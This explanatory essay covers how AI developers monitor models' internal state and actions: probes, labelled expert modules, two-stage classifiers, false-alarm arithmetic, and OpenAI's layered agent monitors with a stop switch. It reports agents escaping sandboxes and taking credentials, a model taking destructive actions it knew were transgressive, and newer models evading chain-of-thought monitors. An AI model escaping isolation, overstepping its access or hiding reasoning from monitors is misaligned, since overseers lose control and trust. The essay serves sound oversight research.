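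OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why a comparison of depth needs a known reference. Fortune (2026) described reports that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers repeatedly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the recurrence so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn this into a number. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

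To limit hidden reasoning, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal, until methods for reading internal state offer similar insight.

Depth is an incomplete measure for agents with several components. While a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. If one agent passes part of this cache to another, the two can share a lot of information that no person can read. Redwood Research warns that such sharing may increase the depth only slightly. Redwood therefore also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate and whether they keep shared memories in unreadable form.

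### Modules with labels

A depth figure doesn't show what the hidden reasoning is about. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose building models so that a monitor can identify the subject by which parts of the model are active. They want a signal that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors rely on are weakening.

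Many large models already have parts that are active only some of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts usually specialise without anyone deciding how, often on surface features of the text. Watts and Sokol propose labelling some experts, for example "virology", "cyberattacks" or "deception", and training them to match their labels.

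In this design, every token first passes through a general section called the commander. A router then sends it to one or more larger modules, such as a generalist or a specialist in virology, and a final section combines the results. The monitor records which labelled experts and modules each token passes through. It needs no decoder trained on activations, because developers fixed the meaning of each label in advance, as a programmer does for a field called `goal`. A label is accurate only if training put the named ability in the labelled part.

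Activity in the virology module alone is weak evidence of harm, since helping a student with homework would cause it too. Watts and Sokol think the most important warning sign is a combination, such as virology together with experts for deception, avoiding detection and long-term planning. Even this can raise false alarms. They note that a model might use its deception experts just to assess whether something it reads online is true.

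When the monitor detects a worrying combination, the system could disable the module, block certain tools or alert staff. Each response adds a control connection. Watts and Sokol warn developers never to penalise a model in training for what the monitor reads, because the model might learn to suppress the signal. They would penalise the model only when its routing doesn't match the label of the training task.

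There is some evidence for parts of the idea. Watts and Sokol cite RouteScan, an earlier method that audits ordinary mixture-of-experts models by their routing, and methods called GRAM and SGTM, which have confined chosen knowledge to particular parts of small models. Nobody has tested the complete design. The paper proposes experiments for it, including these:

- Train a small modular model on artificial tasks, suppress its chain of thought, and check whether a monitor that reads the routing detects more than one that reads only the output.
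- Remove a specialist module and measure whether its skill disappears while other skills survive.
- Compare the model's performance with that of a standard mixture-of-experts model of similar cost.
- Penalise the model for using a labelled expert, and check whether the skill degrades or moves elsewhere.

Removing a module tests for leakage, where an ability also ends up in shared parts of the model. Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice virology exam with four options per question. If it still scores 75% without the virology module, most of the knowledge is elsewhere, and an inactive module would be little reassurance that the model isn't using that knowledge. A drop to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, would mean that the model needs the module.

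Watts and Sokol argue that monitoring can tolerate more leakage than removal can. A monitor only needs the model to use the module whenever it uses the skill, and the model may keep doing so even if it could manage without the module. This is plausible for a model under no pressure to hide. It's much less reassuring if later training happens to reward undetected cheating, because the skills behind the cheating could then spread to unmonitored parts of the model. A dangerous ability may also combine several harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning, without activating any specialist module.

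Stricter separation reduces leakage but can make the model less capable. Sending each token to a single module gives the clearest signal, but it prevents specialist modules from combining their abilities, which could weaken planning. Letting modules exchange information would help with planning, but a dangerous module might then take part in processing nearly every token, making its activity a poor warning signal. The commander involves the same tradeoff, because it preserves general ability but is also an obvious place for dangerous skills to leak into.

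Watts and Sokol expect a moderate loss of capability. They cite a penalty of around 6% for SGTM, and would accept a performance gap of somewhat more than 10% in first experiments. The SGTM figure is only a rough guide, because their design also tries to isolate deception and long-term planning. A useful agent needs these skills for ordinary work, such as negotiating or organising a project, so separating them could reduce capability more than separating virology.

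The design works best if developers build it in from the start, so a company would have to pay for most of a model's training before finding out whether the compartments stay separate at full size. As a cheaper early test, Watts and Sokol suggest copying part of a small open model, training the copy as one specialist and merging it back. They expect this method to separate abilities less cleanly than training from scratch, so a poor result would not rule out the full design.

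## Monitoring of internal state in deployed systems

In 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each described observers that read activations in models with real users or real work. Because almost everything these observers read is harmless, they are harder to use than one would expect from their laboratory scores.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an observer catches 95% of the harmful steps an agent takes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In a laboratory test with 100 steps of each kind, it raises 95 correct alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms are correct.

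If an observer catches 95% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, most of its alerts can still be false when harmful steps are rare. In a million steps of ordinary work, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 95 harmful steps and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

Only the share of harmful steps has changed. If that share is *r*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

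*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When the base rate *r* is tiny, the false alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would catch five more cases and still leave under 1% of alerts real, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of them real. People who find that 99 out of 100 alerts are false are also likely to read the next one less carefully.

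A second reader that uses more compute can check whatever the first one flags. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% of the final alerts are real. The second reader checks only about 10,000 steps out of a million. However, overall detection falls from 95% to about 86%, because both readers have to flag a case.

The developer can recover some of the missed detections by making the first reader more sensitive. If it caught 99% of harmful steps and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the pair would catch 89 cases and raise 500 false alarms, and the second reader would have five times as much work. These figures assume that the two readers make different mistakes. If the second reader agreed with half of the original observer's false alarms, fewer than 2% of the final alerts would be real.

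### Probes on requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect cyberattack requests by reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal state while it processes the user's prompt, so the system can step in before the model answers. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the prompt.

The main obstacle was the length of prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average of a long one. If each token in a ten-token request scores +4 and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here would be +4.

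The table compares both probes with a language model that reads the prompt as text.

| Test prompts | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate short security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
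| Short attack requests, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attack requests, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. Another design, which kept the highest single-token scores, flagged 82% of ordinary very long prompts. Training on long prompts also helped, but made training 22 times as expensive.

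When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% amounts to 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary coding prompts.

Adding a second model reduces the problem: the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone, and such a pair can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. None of the methods reliably handled requests that users had deliberately disguised.

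These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so the probes may do better or worse in live use.

### Two readers on Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing its answer, using activations from many layers at once. In tests on an earlier model, probes that used all the layers let the fewest attacks through.

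Reading the answer as well as the prompt helps because some requests look harmless until the model responds. It also makes training harder, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so a low score on an innocent opening is barely penalized.

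They also smooth the scores so that one odd token doesn't set off the system. If each new score counts for half and the previous average for the other half, a token scoring 6 after a run of tokens scoring −2 raises the average only to 2. A second such token raises it to 4, so a probe with a threshold of 3 would trigger only on the second.

If the smoothed score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a second reader, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. The system then combines the two scores:

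final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the result is too high, the system refuses the request.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested a probe paired with a second reader in a shadow deployment, in which the system read live exchanges without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second reader, and the pair would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

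The 0.05% refusal rate may include refusals of dangerous requests, so the system wrongly refused at most about one exchange in 2,000. The earlier version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which had no probes, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues' complete system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to have one language model read every exchange. Most of the saving comes from the probe. They calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small model.

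The mistakes of the probe and the external classifier also overlapped less than those of two external classifiers. The calculation with two readers depends on this lower overlap, which is also a good reason to read activations even where text is available. In about 1,700 hours of organised attempts to bypass the full system, testers found one serious weakness, and exploiting it did not work on all eight target questions.

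### Reading activations before a release

Both systems address misuse by people. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither deals with a model that is itself misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic looks for signs of misalignment when it audits new models, and publishes the results in reports called system cards. Researchers study the readings in these audits, so the readings do not have to trigger an alarm during a task.

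*Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's training. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active patterns called features. Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). The search periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which one of these features reached its 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

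If the percentile refers to the same set of transcripts, this threshold will flag some of them even when the model has done nothing wrong. That is fine for an audit, because researchers want to read the most suspicious cases first. But the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. From the transcript alone, such an action might look like an honest mistake, but teaching a model a rule won't help much if it already represents the rule and breaks it anyway. "Aware" is an interpretation of the readings, which can show only that patterns associated with wrongdoing were active, provided the researchers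 have labelled those patterns correctly.

Audits can also include interventions. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports running behavioural audits while inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. This requires a control connection, but it can show whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, which reading alone can't. If the model behaves worse when these representations are suppressed, its good behaviour in ordinary tests depended partly on recognising them as tests.

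### Monitors on a company's own agents

OpenAI's monitors are closer to the delivery robot's observer because they follow agents through long tasks inside the company. OpenAI expanded them after an incident in July 2026, which Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI* (2026) summarises. During internal cybersecurity testing, agents escaped their isolated environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its platform. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that testing.

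OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- Activation probes read the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
- An investigative agent can read the agent's whole history and run code to examine the evidence.
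- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

Some of the most sensitive work goes straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), this includes reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier steps to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Skipping the probes costs more than filtering with them first, but it avoids the risk that they filter out a case the reviewer should see.

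The monitors now cover much more activity. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by somewhat less capable models.

After an alert, a separate system called Control Room can stop the agent. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job needs an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing output. When a monitoring system decides to end a job, it sends that ID to Control Room, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request for output fails too. The observer connection and the control connection are therefore separate software, and stopping a job doesn't depend on that job's code.

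OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a real case in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

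The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it designed the new monitors. Neither provides much evidence about reading activations. The September model was in a training run, and the most advanced training runs now bypass the probes, so the result may well be due to the reviewer of text and actions.

Stopping an agent within seconds also helps only if somebody has noticed that it needs stopping. In the September case, the alert took up to 15 minutes to arrive, far longer than the 35 seconds Control Room needs to stop an agent.

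### A state that the model writes itself

All but the first of OpenAI's layers depend largely on text and actions. Watts and Sokol describe monitoring the chain of thought together with actions as the main method AI companies use. They say it can cost up to 20% as much as running the model. To save money, companies often read the text after the agent has acted, when it is too late to prevent a harmful action.

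A programmer decided what the delivery robot's `goal` field would hold, but what a language model writes in its chain of thought depends on its training. A new model's chain of thought can therefore give the monitor less useful information, even if the monitor stays the same.

After releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, according to Watts and Sokol's summary of its findings. Astra appears to do much more complex work than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to its system card. He adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

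A monitor that also reads actions can still track what an agent does when the agent writes down less of its reasoning. If the delivery robot's planner wrote nothing and the robot drove to the wrong room, an observer could still read the motor commands. But it couldn't learn of the plan before the robot moved, and it might not learn the reason for it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes monitoring as a layer of protection that comes after aligning the model, confining it to isolated environments and blocking certain actions. The monitor has to catch alignment failures that the other safeguards let through, so a weaker monitor matters most when a new model's alignment is also in doubt.

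The readings also affect training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is much milder than penalising a model for each flag. But if developers kept choosing the runs with the fewest flags, they could end up with models whose misbehaviour the monitor doesn't detect.

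### Cases that nobody caught

A monitor's false alarms are easy to count because somebody has to deal with each one, but most of the cases it misses stay unknown. Anthropic's shadow deployment, for example, measured how much traffic the system would have refused, but not how many dangerous exchanges it missed. Testers who try to get past a system provide some evidence of what it misses, though they find only the weaknesses they think to look for.

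As a partial remedy, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the sample from a million unflagged items contained three real cases, the best estimate would be 60 in the whole million. But if there were 60, a 5% sample would still contain none of them about one time in twenty, so finding none would not rule out that many missed cases. The estimate also counts only cases that the reviewer recognises.

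The reviewer may have blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's audits, objects that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

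Nearly all the figures in this section come from the companies that built the systems, and Diario TI found no published independent validation of OpenAI's replay. Outsiders have begun to get access to these systems. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining the monitors, with access to OpenAI's internal code and interviews with about a dozen staff. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before later improvements, so their findings don't show whether OpenAI's claims about the current version are correct.

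monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims. Three of these are that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent running out of control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The July incident began with a failure of coverage, which no improvement in a probe's error rate could have fixed. Redwood Research asks for something similar on chains of thought. It wants outside experts to see companies' unredacted test results and run experiments of their own, for instance every six months.

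After an incident, investigators depend on what the system recorded. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to store sensor data and relevant internal state. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, defines testable levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The logging rule doesn't specifically require a record of activations. If it applied to the delivery robot, a log could show when the robot turned towards the charging dock but omit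 the estimates that led the planner to send it there.
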